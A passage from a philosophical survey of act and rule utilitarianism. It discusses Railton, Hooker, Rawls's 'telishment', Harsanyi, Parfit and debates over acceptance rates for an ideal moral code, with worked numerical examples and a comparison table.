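Railton, an American philosopher, accepts that good people will sometimes do this. He distinguishes subjective consequentialism, which tells people to try to work out the best act whenever they face a choice, from objective consequentialism, which says the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. A "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to lead a life that meets the objective standard and uses whatever ways of thinking serve that purpose. Railton compares such a person to a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. On a coach's advice, the player learns to concentrate on the game for its own sake, and he wins more often.

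Railton's main example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and normally sees her every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he decides to make an extra trip. If he gave the fare to Oxfam instead, it would pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would do more good, even after counting Linda's unhappiness and any damage to the marriage, and that Juan knows this but goes to see her anyway.

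According to Railton, this is the wrong act, but Juan may still have the best character open to him. Juan would have stayed at home and written the cheque only if he were less devoted to Linda, and he might then become cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his whole life. Sidgwick had written that a utilitarian must think it always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will produce the most happiness. Railton replies that a utilitarian can approve of a character that sometimes leads people to choose an act they believe will produce less happiness.

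Railton rejects the alternative view that an act is right if it comes from the best character a person could have, because such an act can still have worse consequences than something else the person could have done. But he allows that if a single exceptional act would destroy a valuable disposition, the loss may be great enough that the act is not right. This doesn't excuse Juan, because Railton supposes that staying at home once would leave Juan's character unchanged.

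Although Juan doesn't love Linda for the sake of the general good, he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this condition is itself the problem, because the kind of relationship two people have depends partly on the conditions that govern it, as well as on their daily motives. Railton can answer that most commitments are conditional, and that hardly anyone would admire a husband whose devotion could survive any moral objection. This seems a fair answer about marriage, but it is less reassuring about a surgeon who refuses to kill patients only as long as she believes that refusing does the most good.

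### Following good advice and acting wrongly

Many act utilitarians also judge rules, motives, decision procedures and blame directly, each by its own consequences. This view is called global consequentialism. In an example from Hooker, one procedure leads to 990 acts that are the best available and 10 disasters, while another leads to 1,000 acts that all fall slightly short of the best. If a disaster loses 1,000 units of well-being and a slight shortfall loses one, the first procedure loses 10,000 units and the second only 1,000. A global consequentialist therefore recommends the second procedure, even though every act it produces is wrong.

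Roger Crisp, Bart Streumer and Gerald Lang have argued that such combinations are paradoxical, because a person is required to use the best procedure and then condemned for doing what it selects. Julia Driver has replied to this charge, as have Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. The usual act-consequentialist reply, as Hooker describes it, is that there are three questions with different answers: which procedure a person should use, which act is right, and whether anyone should blame her.

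This reply works well when the agent doesn't know that the procedure has led her to the wrong act. Suppose a doctor follows the best available guidelines and gives a drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy. It doesn't seem paradoxical to say that she gave the wrong drug but was right to follow the guidelines.

Separating the two works less well when the agent knows which act would be best. Hooker imagines that your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, nobody saw you, and you can tell that the truth will only annoy her and make the office tense. Your best decision procedure includes a rule against lying, and no disaster threatens, so you tell the truth. If the lie had the higher expected value, an act utilitarian must say that you acted wrongly, and you could have known it at the time. The two judgements are still consistent, since it can be good to be the kind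 of person who won't lie even when lying would be best. But they give you conflicting guidance when you have to answer.

Blame causes more trouble. If people should blame someone only when blaming her does the most good, they might have to blame her for a right act that she chose by the recommended procedure. Hooker finds this extremely counterintuitive, though not inconsistent. An act utilitarian can avoid it by linking blame to the procedure, so that people deserve blame when they break the rules they ought to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a much more reasonable position. But on that view, a surgeon who committed the one murder in ten that really was best would deserve blame for doing the right thing.

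### Whether utilitarians would have to keep their theory secret

Some patients might avoid hospitals if they learned that their surgeons thought it right to kill whenever killing would do the most good, even if the surgeons firmly promised never to act on this belief. An act utilitarian who taught medical students would then have a reason to tell them that killing a patient is always wrong, and not to mention the exceptions she believes in.

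Sidgwick accepted this kind of conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too. Williams called the attitude "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suggests an elite who know the true morality and manage everyone else with a simpler one. Hare denied that he was dividing people into archangels and proles, but he thought that those who can't choose principles for themselves should get them from people they trust to do it.

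De Lazari-Radek and Singer have defended Sidgwick on this point, and Hooker has argued against them. Hooker thinks moral requirements should be suitable as public rules, which in John Rawls's words means that "general awareness of their universal acceptance would have desirable effects". A rule permitting secret murders when they do the most good would almost certainly fail this test.

Railton replies that such a requirement begs the question against consequentialists, because it exempts the teaching of a moral theory from being judged by its consequences. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity horribly unless people think like Kantians. Consequentialists would then have good reason to convert everyone, including themselves, to Kantianism, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. Railton does not think this refutes consequentialism, because a theory can be true even if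 believing it does harm.

Railton is right that a true theory could be harmful to believe, and philosophers accept this about theories in other fields. But someone who thinks that morality exists partly so that people can justify their conduct to one another will not see publicity as an arbitrary extra condition. The surgeon could never offer her justification to the man she was about to kill, or to the patients in the next ward. Railton's argument shows that an act utilitarian can consistently reject the publicity requirement, but it gives others much less reason to reject it.

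### The murder that really would do the most good

The distinction between criterion and procedure is a good answer to the fear that act utilitarians would make dangerous surgeons. A surgeon who followed their advice would refuse to consider the operation, would be horrified if a colleague suggested it, and would bring up her children to feel the same way. But opponents of the theory can describe a case in which her judgement is reliable. If she is right 99 times in 100, and the stakes are as before, the expected value of killing is (0.99 × 4) − (0.01 × 50), or a gain of 3.46 lives. She may still do well to be someone who would never kill, because she can't acquire a willingness to kill that operates only in cases like this one. But by the act utilitarian criterion, her refusal in this case is still wrong, and the murder would have been right.

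The same judgement applies to everyone around the surgeon. Suppose a nurse discovers the surgeon's plan and knows that it would do the most good. An act utilitarian can praise the nurse for being the kind of person who would rush in to stop it, but must also say that she acts wrongly if she does, because five people would die instead of one.

Hare would answer that the example is so far from ordinary life that nobody should trust an intuition about it. That answer rests on Smart and his successors' arguments about intuitions, which the distinction between criterion and procedure doesn't strengthen. Like the appeal to side effects, the distinction also gives the surgeon the wrong kind of reason to refuse, because neither her likely mistakes nor the harm she might do in other cases concerns what she would be doing to this man.

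An act utilitarian could change the criterion of rightness to match the decision procedure, so that the rules people ought to follow also determine which acts are right. Hooker points out that anyone who does this has become a rule utilitarian.

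## How rule utilitarianism selects its rules, and the case for it

Rule utilitarianism holds that the best rules determine which acts are right. If those rules forbid a surgeon to kill her patient, she acts rightly by refusing, even if the killing would have done more good. A rule utilitarian therefore needs a way to work out which rules are best.

### From a list of codes to a verdict

The method has five steps:

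1. List the moral codes that people might accept.
2. Estimate how much well-being there would be if people in general accepted each one.
3. Subtract the cost of teaching it to them.
4. Pick the code with the highest result.
5. Judge each act by whether that code forbids it.

The consequences of a particular act matter only at the last step, and only if a rule in the code refers to them, as one about helping people in danger would.

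Nobody can calculate exactly how good the consequences of a code of rules would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such estimates will often be impressionistic but can still guide us, as legislators say similar estimates guide them. We can tell without figures that a code permitting theft would do badly, but choosing between two decent codes about lying is much harder.

Hooker's book gives the best-known account of what to estimate. His formula, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ideal Code, Real World* quotes in full, comes to this:

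According to Hooker's rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value for well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of each new generation throughout the world internalized it. The burdens of getting people to internalize a code count against it. If several codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality applies.

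Hooker uses "internalizing" to mean accepting. Smith points out in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that people who have internalized a code may still break it, because they misapply a rule or give in to temptation. Hooker sets the "overwhelming majority" at 90 per cent, so the code's rules also have to deal with some people who have not internalized it.

The code is for new generations because Hooker doesn't want existing prejudices to affect the result. Suppose a society has brought its members up to believe that women should obey men. Persuading them otherwise would be slow and painful, and if that difficulty counted against an equal code, the society's existing sexism would count in favour of a sexist one. The best code would also then vary from place to place. A code against racism would have been harder to introduce in Mississippi in the 1960s than in Michigan, and Hooker wants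 the same code for both. He therefore imagines teaching each code to children who have not yet learned any morality.

Several critics have asked who would teach these children. If the teachers already accept the ideal code, somebody must have taught it to them. If they don't, they have their own upbringing to overcome, and the calculation must again include the burdens that Hooker meant to leave out. One can treat the teachers as a simplifying assumption, but then the calculation no longer measures how hard it would be for any real society to adopt the code.

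Hooker calls himself a consequentialist rather than a utilitarian because he gives priority to the worst off. The earlier example compared giving 10,000 people 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 others 10 units each with giving the two groups 8 and 9 units each. The first arrangement has the larger total. But if the well-being of the worse-off group counts five times as much, the first scores (1 × 5 × 10,000) + (10 × 100,000), or 1,050,000, and the second scores (8 × 5 × 10,000) + (9 × 100,000), or 1,300,000. Hooker adopts this priority hesitantly, and a strict rule utilitarian leaves it out.

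The tie-break favours conventional morality because social changes regularly have effects that nobody expected, and these are usually bad. The further a new code departs from the old one, the more unexpected effects it can have. People should therefore change their existing rules only when they expect the change to do more good than keeping them.

### Why acceptance replaced compliance

Some later rule utilitarians stopped judging rules by the consequences of compliance, but the economist John Harsanyi still did so in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985). He assumed only that all morally motivated people would follow the rule.

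Assuming perfect compliance is a problem because it also assumes perfect judgement. Take a rule that allows surgeons to kill a patient whenever this really would do the most good. Suppose, as before, that surgeons conclude ten times that they should kill and are right once, and that a correct killing gains 4 lives while a mistaken one loses 50. Surgeons who complied perfectly would kill only once, so the rule would save four more lives than a flat prohibition. But surgeons who merely accepted the rule would act on all ten conclusions, and the net result would be (1 × 4) − (9 × 50) = −446 lives. A rule utilitarian who judges rules by perfect compliance therefore has to approve of this rule, but one who judges them by acceptance can reject it.

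A compliance test leaves out some harmful effects of accepting a rule. Hooker considers a rule that forbids parents to take any special interest in their own children. Living by it would distress many parents, and some could obey it only by suppressing their affection, which would be bad for them and worse for the children.

### The cost of teaching a code

Accepting a code takes years of upbringing, and this has a cost for both teachers and learners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two codes. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, and is worth *n* once people accept it. Code B is more complicated and asks for more, and is worth *n* + 5. But Code A costs only 1 to teach and Code B costs 7:

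- Code A: *n* − 1
- Code B: *n* + 5 − 7 = *n* − 2

Code A scores 1 higher than Code B, although people would be better off under Code B once they had accepted it. Code B would score higher only if the burden of teaching it were less than 6.

A code takes more effort to teach the more rules it has, the more complicated they are and the more they go against natural inclination. Children start out caring mostly about themselves and a few other people. Sidgwick and many later utilitarians thought that people can care passionately about some people or weakly about everyone, but not passionately about everyone. If so, a code that made people completely impartial would leave them caring only weakly about anyone. Even if this is too pessimistic, each further step towards impartiality is harder to teach, and at some point the benefit no longer justifies the effort.

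Rule utilitarians therefore have an answer to the complaint that act utilitarianism asks too much. Hooker's code requires people to help those in greater need, even if this adds up to a significant sacrifice over a lifetime, but it requires no more than that. Someone who gives that much may also replace her dirty shoes. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the possibility that the code asks too little. In its example, Molly could save hundreds of children from going blind by giving her entire fortune to Oxfam. Hooker's code apparently lets her keep all or most of it, though many people also believe that one should sometimes give up personal projects for a much greater good.

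### The surgeon, the promise and the sheriff under the best code

Critics of act utilitarianism made the surgeon's killing do the most good by supposing that nobody would ever find out. Even if one operation stayed secret, a rule permitting such killings could not, because nearly everyone would have learned it, including the patients. Suppose the rule led to 25 successful killings, each saving four lives on balance, for a total of 100. If fear of hospitals then led to the deaths of just one in every 10,000 of a million patients, those 100 deaths would cancel the gain, even before counting surgeons' mistakes. The best code almost certainly forbids the killing, so it is wrong even when this surgeon's judgement is correct and her secret is safe, and the nurse who rushes in to stop her is right to do so.

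A public scheme is harder to rule out. In 1975 the British philosopher John Harris described a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed whenever that person's organs would save two or more others. The scheme involves no secret that could be discovered and no surgeon who could misjudge the case, and it gives everyone a better chance of a long life. A rule utilitarian can reply that it would be extremely hard to teach people to accept being killed, or to let their children be killed, and that some people would take less care of their health. These problems may well be enough to reject the lottery, but the difficulty of teaching people to accept being killed is a strange reason for thinking it wrong to kill them.

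The verdict on Smart's desert-island promise also changes, but not in every case. If people accepted a rule that they could break promises to the dead whenever nobody else knew and breaking them did more good, the dying could not rely on their friends' promises. The best code would probably require Smart to give the money to the jockey club if the hospital would do only slightly more good with it. Ross would have agreed. But Hooker's code makes an exception for disasters, and he thinks that preventing a single death can justify breaking a minor promise. If the X-ray machine would save lives, the hospital might get the money. Most people would probably accept both answers.

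McCloskey's sheriff can calm the town only because its people believe that courts convict the guilty. If everyone had learned a code that let officials frame the innocent to prevent a riot, a conviction would no longer calm anybody. A rule utilitarian can therefore condemn the sheriff's plan while accepting that it would save hundreds of lives on this occasion. This verdict is less secure than the one about the surgeon, because hundreds of deaths may count as a disaster.

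### Rawls on punishment and promises

Rawls later became a leading critic of utilitarianism, but *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) defends it against examples like the sheriff. The paper distinguishes between justifying a practice and justifying an action that falls under it. If a boy asks his father why a certain man is in jail, the answer is that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail, the answer is that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge gives the first kind of answer and a legislator gives the second. So a utilitarian can justify the institution of punishment by its good effects, while the rules of that institution allow judges to punish only the guilty.

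A critic will ask why the best institution wouldn't let officials punish innocent people when this was useful. Rawls answered by imagining an institution that did, which he called "telishment". Its officials may arrange the trial and conviction of an innocent man whenever they think this is in society's best interests, provided there is a wave of crimes like the one they accuse him of. Rawls asked who would check on these officials, given that their work depends on deceiving everyone else. Ordinary people would not know whether a convicted man was a criminal or a victim, and would wonder whether they might be next. Rawls thought these hazards were so great that a utilitarian justification of telishment was most unlikely.

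Rawls also explained why act utilitarians get promises wrong. They treat rules as summaries of what has usually worked best, which anyone may set aside in an unusual case. But some rules define a practice, and the acts they govern would not exist without them. A baseball player who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole would seem not to understand the game. Similarly, someone who thinks he may break a promise whenever that would be best on the whole doesn't understand what a promise is. Under the practice of promising, people are excused for breaking a promise to avoid extremely severe consequences, but they may not weigh general utility in ordinary cases.

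The argument about telishment depends on facts about its effects. One question in MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on Rawls is whether utilitarian considerations would definitely lead us to reject it. A version with better safeguards, one that let a panel of judges convict one innocent person per generation, would be less hazardous than the one Rawls described. But convictions would still reassure people less once people knew that some were false.

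A more serious problem is that the sheriff can know he is only pretending to punish someone and still ask whether he should step outside the practice this once. Rawls's account of what a judge may do as a judge doesn't settle that question, just as the rules of baseball don't settle whether a player should leave the field to help a drowning child. The account also doesn't apply to the surgeon, since people could kill each other before anyone had a rule against it. Rawls himself thought that practices define relatively few of the acts in moral life. Brandt and Hooker avoid this limitation by judging whole moral codes, whose rules don't have to define the acts they forbid.

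### Whether the best rules match what people already believe

Hooker's main argument for rule utilitarianism is that it fits our considered moral judgements better than other theories that offer an impartial justification for them. He uses reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they support each other. Ross's list of basic duties fits our judgements about particular acts at least as well, because he took the duties from those judgements. But Ross has no deeper principle that explains them. Rule utilitarianism endorses much the same duties and explains all of them by the good that accepting them does. When two theories fit our judgements about equally well, Hooker prefers the one that assumes less.

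This will not persuade people who share Smart's distrust of ordinary convictions. Others object that the theory approves the right rules for the wrong reasons. It makes the wrongness of killing a patient depend on facts such as how often surgeons make mistakes and how much children can learn. Suppose a harmless pill let everyone learn complicated rules easily and never misapply them. The best code might then permit the surgeon to kill, although she would be doing the same thing to her patient. A rule utilitarian can reply that intuitions about such a distant world deserve little trust. That is a fair point about the pill, but the theory gives the wrong kind of reason even in our own world, as the appeal to side effects did. Rule utilitarians do at least reach the right verdict in the secret case, which act utilitarians could not.

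Susan Wolf and David Copp give a different reason to think the theory fits. On their view, morality is a social practice with a purpose, which Copp describes as enabling people to live together with little conflict, meet their needs and cooperate. If this is what morality is for, it makes sense to judge acts by the rules that best serve that purpose. Hooker agrees with this view of morality, but he thinks it needs its own argument, which would have to show that it fits our moral beliefs better than rival views do.

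### Whether consequentialists should prefer rules

Other defenders start from the value of good consequences. They argue that the main purpose of moral judgment is to help people decide what to do, and that generally accepted rules lead to better decisions than case-by-case calculation does. They conclude that anyone who cares about results should judge acts by rules.

An act utilitarian can accept nearly all of this and reject the conclusion. As Yoshimura notes in a Japanese survey of the debate, *規則帰結主義を巡る論争* (2024), the argument loses most of its force once one separates the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. If people do more good by following rules, they should follow them, but it doesn't follow that the rules make their acts right. Rule utilitarians can answer that a standard nobody should use has little point, which is reasonable if one already thinks that a moral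 standard has to guide people's choices and be public. Railton's story of the demon who punishes everyone except Kantians was meant to show that a moral standard doesn't have to meet these conditions.

The argument also gives no reason to people who don't already accept that consequences are what matter. Hooker therefore doesn't rely on it, although it is the argument one might expect from a utilitarian.

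### Rules that everyone would agree to

If people would all choose the same moral code under fair conditions, their agreement seems to give it some authority. Several philosophers have argued that people would choose the code that does the most good, though these philosophers disagree about what makes the conditions fair.

Harsanyi secures fairness through ignorance. In the model behind Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, someone makes a moral judgement by asking what she would prefer if she were equally likely to turn out to be any member of society. With *N* people, each has a probability of 1/*N*, so the expected utility of living under a code is:

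EU(code) = (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *N*

Here *U*₁ is the first person's utility under that code, and so on up to the last person's. The formula gives the average level of well-being. When the number of people is fixed, the code with the highest average also has the highest total, so a rational chooser picks the rule utilitarian's code.

This also means that the chooser is as indifferent to distribution as any utilitarian. In the example with 110,000 people, she prefers the unequal arrangement because its average is about 9.2 units, while the other's is about 8.9. Rawls's theory of justice also puts people behind a "veil of ignorance", which deprives them of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and circumstances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). But Rawls refused to let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. Moehler (2018) argues that this refusal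 was a deliberate moral choice, meant to protect the separateness of persons, and that Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances reflects a prior commitment to utilitarianism. If so, we have to settle the moral question of whether to allow that assumption before we can get an answer from decision theory.

Brandt lets the choosers know who they are. They have full information about how each code would affect everyone, the usual mixture of selfish and unselfish concerns, and roughly equal bargaining power. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), looks instead for rules that everyone has sufficient reason to want everyone to accept. He thinks impartial reasons are always sufficient, even when a person's own interests count against them, and concludes that everyone has sufficient reason to want the rules whose acceptance would be best for people overall.

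The objection to Harsanyi applies here too, because Parfit's argument depends heavily on its premise. A man who knew that a code would lead to his death might reasonably deny that its benefits to strangers gave him sufficient reason to want it. The problem is easier to see in Sanford Levy's version of the argument. He assumes that no one could reasonably reject a code whose burdens on her are smaller than the total burdens that every other code would put on other people. But people deny this when they say the television station should rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are.

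### What "morally permissible" refers to

A more recent argument, from the philosophy of language, starts from the fact that people's use of a word doesn't by itself settle what the word refers to. Call something "grue" if it is green and someone discovers it before the year 3000, or if it is blue and nobody discovers it before then. Every green thing found so far is also grue, yet "green" refers to being green, not to being grue. People have also often mistaken fool's gold for gold, but the word "gold" doesn't refer to both. One explanation is that a word refers to the property that best balances fitting the way people use the word with being natural. A natural property has a short definition without arbitrary parts, and being grue does not.

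Mokriski (2020), in *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*, applies this idea to the words "morally permissible". He asks whether some acts are wrong even when they promote the good, whether there is a limit to how much good people must do, whether anything besides well-being is worth pursuing for its own sake, whether people may favour those close to them, and whether the distribution of well-being matters. On the ordinary moral view, the answer to each question is yes.

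Act utilitarians always answer no, so their definition of "permissible" is simple but fits ordinary use badly. Theorists like Ross answer yes, but they have to write each answer into their definition, which needs a list of prohibitions with exceptions to each, a level of good that counts as enough, and weights for knowledge, friendship, desert and so on. Many of these details look arbitrary, since a slightly different weight would have done just as well. Rule utilitarians also answer yes, but they get most of their answers from one short definition and facts about human beings. For example, the best code lets parents favour their children because people live better under it. Mokriski concludes that rule utilitarianism balances simplicity and fit with ordinary use better than either rival, though other theories he doesn't consider might do equally well.

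Mokriski accepts that the best code may draw some lines where people don't expect them and may explain familiar rules in an unfamiliar way. He replies that physics also explains ordinary objects in ways nobody expected. This is a good reply if, as the argument assumes, moral properties are natural properties of the kind science could investigate. Someone who thinks wrongness is a basic property of its own can say that it is equally natural whichever acts turn out to have it.

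The argument also gives no way of measuring how much fit to give up for a simpler definition, so an act utilitarian could still say that simplicity should count for more. And Mokriski's definition is shorter than the one Hooker defends. Mokriski admits that filling in the details may make rule utilitarianism less natural, but expects it to remain far simpler than Ross's theory. That seems right, but figures such as 90 per cent acceptance are arbitrary, much as the weights in a theory like Ross's are.

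## Rules chosen for a society whose members do not all accept them

Hooker has a good reason for setting his figure below 100 per cent, although the choice of 90 may look arbitrary. A code that would do the most good if everyone accepted it may be a very bad guide for people who have to live with thieves and murderers.

### What a code for a perfect society leaves out

If everyone in a society had learned the rules against assault, theft and lying so thoroughly that nobody ever broke them, and everyone knew this, rules about punishment would be useless. There would be nobody to deter and nobody dangerous to lock up. Teaching those rules would still take effort, so a code without them would score higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule utilitarian who assumes such a society has to leave punishment out of the best code. The same is true of a rule permitting self-defence,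 which matters only when somebody attacks.

This argument assumes that everyone complies with the code. A society in which everyone accepted the code but did not always follow it might still need some penalties, but it would not need rules about people who reject morality altogether.

These omissions become dangerous when someone follows the code in a society where not everyone accepts it. "Never use violence" is simpler to teach than a rule with an exception for self-defence, and if everybody lived by it there would be no wars or assaults. But if a few people didn't accept it, they could do whatever they liked to everyone else.

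Derek Parfit noticed that a code for a perfect society may also permit too much. Consider the rule "Harm nobody, but if anyone else does harm, do whatever you like." If everyone follows it, nobody does any harm and the second half never applies. The rule therefore does about as well as an ordinary prohibition on harming people. If we may follow any rule that ties for best, we may do anything once a single person has hurt somebody. Hooker could exclude this rule by using conventional morality to break the tie. That wouldn't exclude the pacifist rule, which is best without a tie because it is easier to teach. Parfit called this kind of difficulty the ideal world objection.

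### Which acceptance rate to use

Brandt and Hooker avoid these results by supposing that only 90 per cent of people accept the code. Hooker wanted a figure high enough to respect the idea that moral rules are for everyone, but low enough that the code must deal properly with people who reject it. In 2006 the philosopher Michael Ridge objected that 89 or 91 per cent would serve just as well, and that something so important about morality should not be arbitrary.

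Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, concede that the two considerations don't require an acceptance rate of exactly 90 per cent. They think this matters very little unless the chosen rate leads to implausible rules. That is fair if every rate between 80 and 95 per cent leads to the same code. But if two nearby rates lead to different codes, an act could be wrong at one rate and permissible at the other, with no good reason to prefer either verdict.

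An invented example with three codes shows how much the method of comparison can matter. Each figure is the well-being that a code would produce if a given share of people accepted it, minus the well-being lost in teaching it.

| Code | 50 per cent accept | 75 per cent accept | 90 per cent accept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 3 | 5 |

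Code A might consist of rules that require people to trust one another, which work very well when nearly everyone accepts them but leave people open to exploitation when many don't. Code B is more cautious and does fairly well however many people accept it. Code C is demanding and does a lot of good once three-quarters of people accept it, but winning over another 15 per cent takes such harsh teaching that most of the benefit disappears.

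Code A is best at a fixed acceptance rate of 90 per cent. Ridge proposed averaging a code's expected value over every rate from 0 to 100 per cent. If these three rates represent the whole range, code B is best on his measure.

Besides avoiding an arbitrary figure, Ridge wanted a code that could cope with different levels of acceptance. For example, if 90 per cent of people already accept good moral rules, urging those rules on the neighbours seems arrogant, so a code designed for that rate would forbid it. But if only 60 per cent accept them, such campaigning might be a necessary evil and even a duty. Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's code already includes a general duty to do good for others, up to a limit on self-sacrifice. This duty requires people to campaign when nothing else they could do would help more, and it doesn't need to mention how many people accept the code. The reply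 works for campaigning but helps less with a code like A, most of whose rules depend on trust.

Averaging has its own problem, because one extreme figure can decide the result. In Hooker and Fletcher's example, one code is worth 100 whether 1, 50 or 100 per cent of people accept it. A second is worth 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 at the other two rates. The averages are 100 and 101, so Ridge has to choose the second code, even if there is no chance that everyone will accept it. Hooker and Fletcher also complain that comparing just three codes at every whole percentage would take more than 300 calculations. This is a weaker objection, since they admit that comparing codes at a single rate already involves a lot of guesswork.

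Smith suggests a third method for a generation deciding which code to teach the next. The teachers can partly control how many people accept a code, for example by using harsher or gentler methods, and beyond some point the drawbacks of raising acceptance further outweigh the benefits. They should therefore find the acceptance rate at which each code does best, choose the code with the highest value at its own best rate, and aim for that rate. In the table, they would teach code C and try to stop at 75 per cent acceptance. Choosing code A for its 10 units would seem irrational when they could get 12.

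But the teachers might miss. If they aimed for 75 per cent and reached 90, they would get only 3 units, and if they reached 50 they would get nothing. Tobia, in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance* (2013), therefore proposes weighting the value at each rate by the chance of reaching it:

EV(code) = Σ P(*r*) × V(*r*)

Here *r* is a possible acceptance rate, P(*r*) is the probability that this share of people would accept the code, and V(*r*) is the code's value if they did. If rates of 50 and 90 per cent are equally likely, code B has an expected value of 8 however likely a rate of 75 per cent is, and code C has a higher expected value than B only if the probability of a 75 per cent rate is above about 0.62. If a rate of 90 per cent were nearly certain, code A would have the highest expected value.

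Tobia's method seems the best of these, because if we already judge codes by their expected value, we have no reason to ignore how likely each rate of acceptance is. The probabilities can also differ between codes, since it is harder to get people to accept a demanding code.

Parfit hoped to avoid choosing a rate by finding a code that would be best at every rate. None of the three codes in the table qualifies, because B is best at 50 per cent, C at 75 and A at 90. Parfit thought that conditional rules could solve this, and one could write a fourth code under which people followed B's, C's or A's rules depending on how many others accepted the code. But people would have to learn three sets of rules and work out which one applied. They would also find it harder to rely on others, since a neighbour who keeps promises only while acceptance is high may decide that it has fallen.

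### What everyone else does

How much good a code would do depends on what the people who don't accept it are like, as well as on how many of them there are. If 90 per cent of people accept the code, the society will need little enforcement if the rest accept something very similar, but a great deal if they are violent criminals.

Smith shows that partial acceptance can change which code is best. In Smith's example, only one of two people accepts the code their society teaches. A strict code requires an act worth 100 units. An easier code requires an act worth 90, which is also in each person's own interest. Conventional morality requires an act worth only 10. The person who rejects the code loses 5 units through guilt, and 25 more through other people's disapproval if he visibly breaks it.

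If he simply follows his own interest, the totals are:

- Strict code: 100 + 90 − 30 = 160
- Easier code: 90 + 90 − 5 = 175

If he follows conventional morality instead, they are:

- Strict code: 100 + 10 − 30 = 80
- Easier code: 90 + 10 − 30 = 70

So the easier code is better if people who reject the code are selfish, and the strict one is better if they are conventional. Smith sees no good reason for a theorist to assume one rather than the other, and thinks this problem is fatal to every version of rule utilitarianism unless someone solves it.

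Shang Long Yeo replied in 2017 that a rule utilitarian can assign probabilities to what these people would do. With Smith's figures, the strict code has the higher expected value if the person is less than 40 per cent likely to be selfish. Smith doubts that anyone could find out these probabilities, especially for people in the distant future. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't seem fatal to rule utilitarianism, since act utilitarians face something like it whenever an act's effects depend on what later generations do.

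Smith's other objection concerns rules that require different actions depending on what others do. Three factories stand on a river, which stays healthy if at most one discharges its waste. Burning the waste is safe but costs more. A seemingly sensible code calls for each owner to burn if exactly one of the others is discharging, and otherwise to discharge, since burning would be futile if both others discharge and unnecessary if neither does. If all three discharge, each has obeyed the code and the river is filthy. If two burn and one discharges, each has again obeyed the code, but the river is healthy. The consequences of everyone following this code are therefore indeterminate.

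Yeo again answers by using probabilities. If the two patterns were equally likely, the code's value would be halfway between the values of a filthy river and a healthy one. Many people are drawn to rule utilitarianism by the question "What if everyone did that?" Yoshimura wonders whether Yeo's answer fits that question, because the question seems to set aside what people are likely to do. Hooker's code needs few rules that refer to other people's compliance, because it uses them only to discourage free riding.

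### Judging a code by the results of teaching it

Several recent rule utilitarians, including Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller, no longer stipulate an acceptance rate. They hold that an act is wrong if it violates the code that would be best to teach to everyone except people with serious cognitive or motivational deficits. Some pupils will learn the code well, some will learn a distorted version and a few won't care about it, and all of these results count in deciding which code is best. The best code will include rules about punishment, because the teaching will predictably fail sometimes.

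This also gives a better answer to Smith's question about people who reject the code. They would be people who had been taught the code but had not come to accept it, so the theorist has to estimate how they would behave but doesn't have to invent a character for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a code taught to everyone is public knowledge, as many philosophers think a moral code should be.

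Timothy Miller evaluates each code together with a method of teaching and enforcing it. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* (2018), objects that this leaves the problem unsolved, because the same method may lead to different acceptance rates, and people who set out to use one method may end up using another. In Tobia's example, a code is worth 10 if people teach it by one method and 2 if they use any of three others. If they have a one in ten chance of ending up with the first method, the code's expected value is (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 2), or 2.8. Another code is never worth more than 8 but has an expected value of 6.4.

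Tobia is right that talking about teaching doesn't remove the uncertainty. But expected value deals with uncertainty about teaching methods in the same way as uncertainty about acceptance rates, so a teaching version that uses expected value still seems better than one that fixes acceptance at 90 per cent. It still makes a large assumption, because it judges what people do now by what would happen if someone taught the ideal code to the whole of the next generation, which nobody is about to do.

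### Judging an act by a world that is not ours

Podgorski argues in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018) that the problem all along was judging an act by events in a very different world. Assuming that everyone accepts a code is only the most obvious way of doing this, and a theory that assumes a lower acceptance rate still does it.

Podgorski's example, as Yoshimura presents it, involves two machines and the rule "Jump at noon, whatever the circumstances." The first machine produces an enormous amount of good if everyone accepts the rule. The second does enormous harm if anyone jumps at noon while some people don't accept the rule. Hardly anyone accepts it, so a person who jumps at noon will cause a disaster and do no good. But the code that would do the most good if everyone accepted it contains this rule, so if that is the best code, she is required to jump.

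Assuming a lower acceptance rate doesn't avoid the problem, because one can set the machines to respond to 80 or 90 per cent acceptance instead. Averaging over all the rates doesn't avoid it either, because one can make the first machine's reward large enough to dominate the average. The teaching version has the same weakness if the machine rewards people for teaching the rule. Hooker would normally rely on his exception for disasters, but the first machine responds only to the unconditional rule, so a code that allows exceptions loses the reward and is no longer the best.

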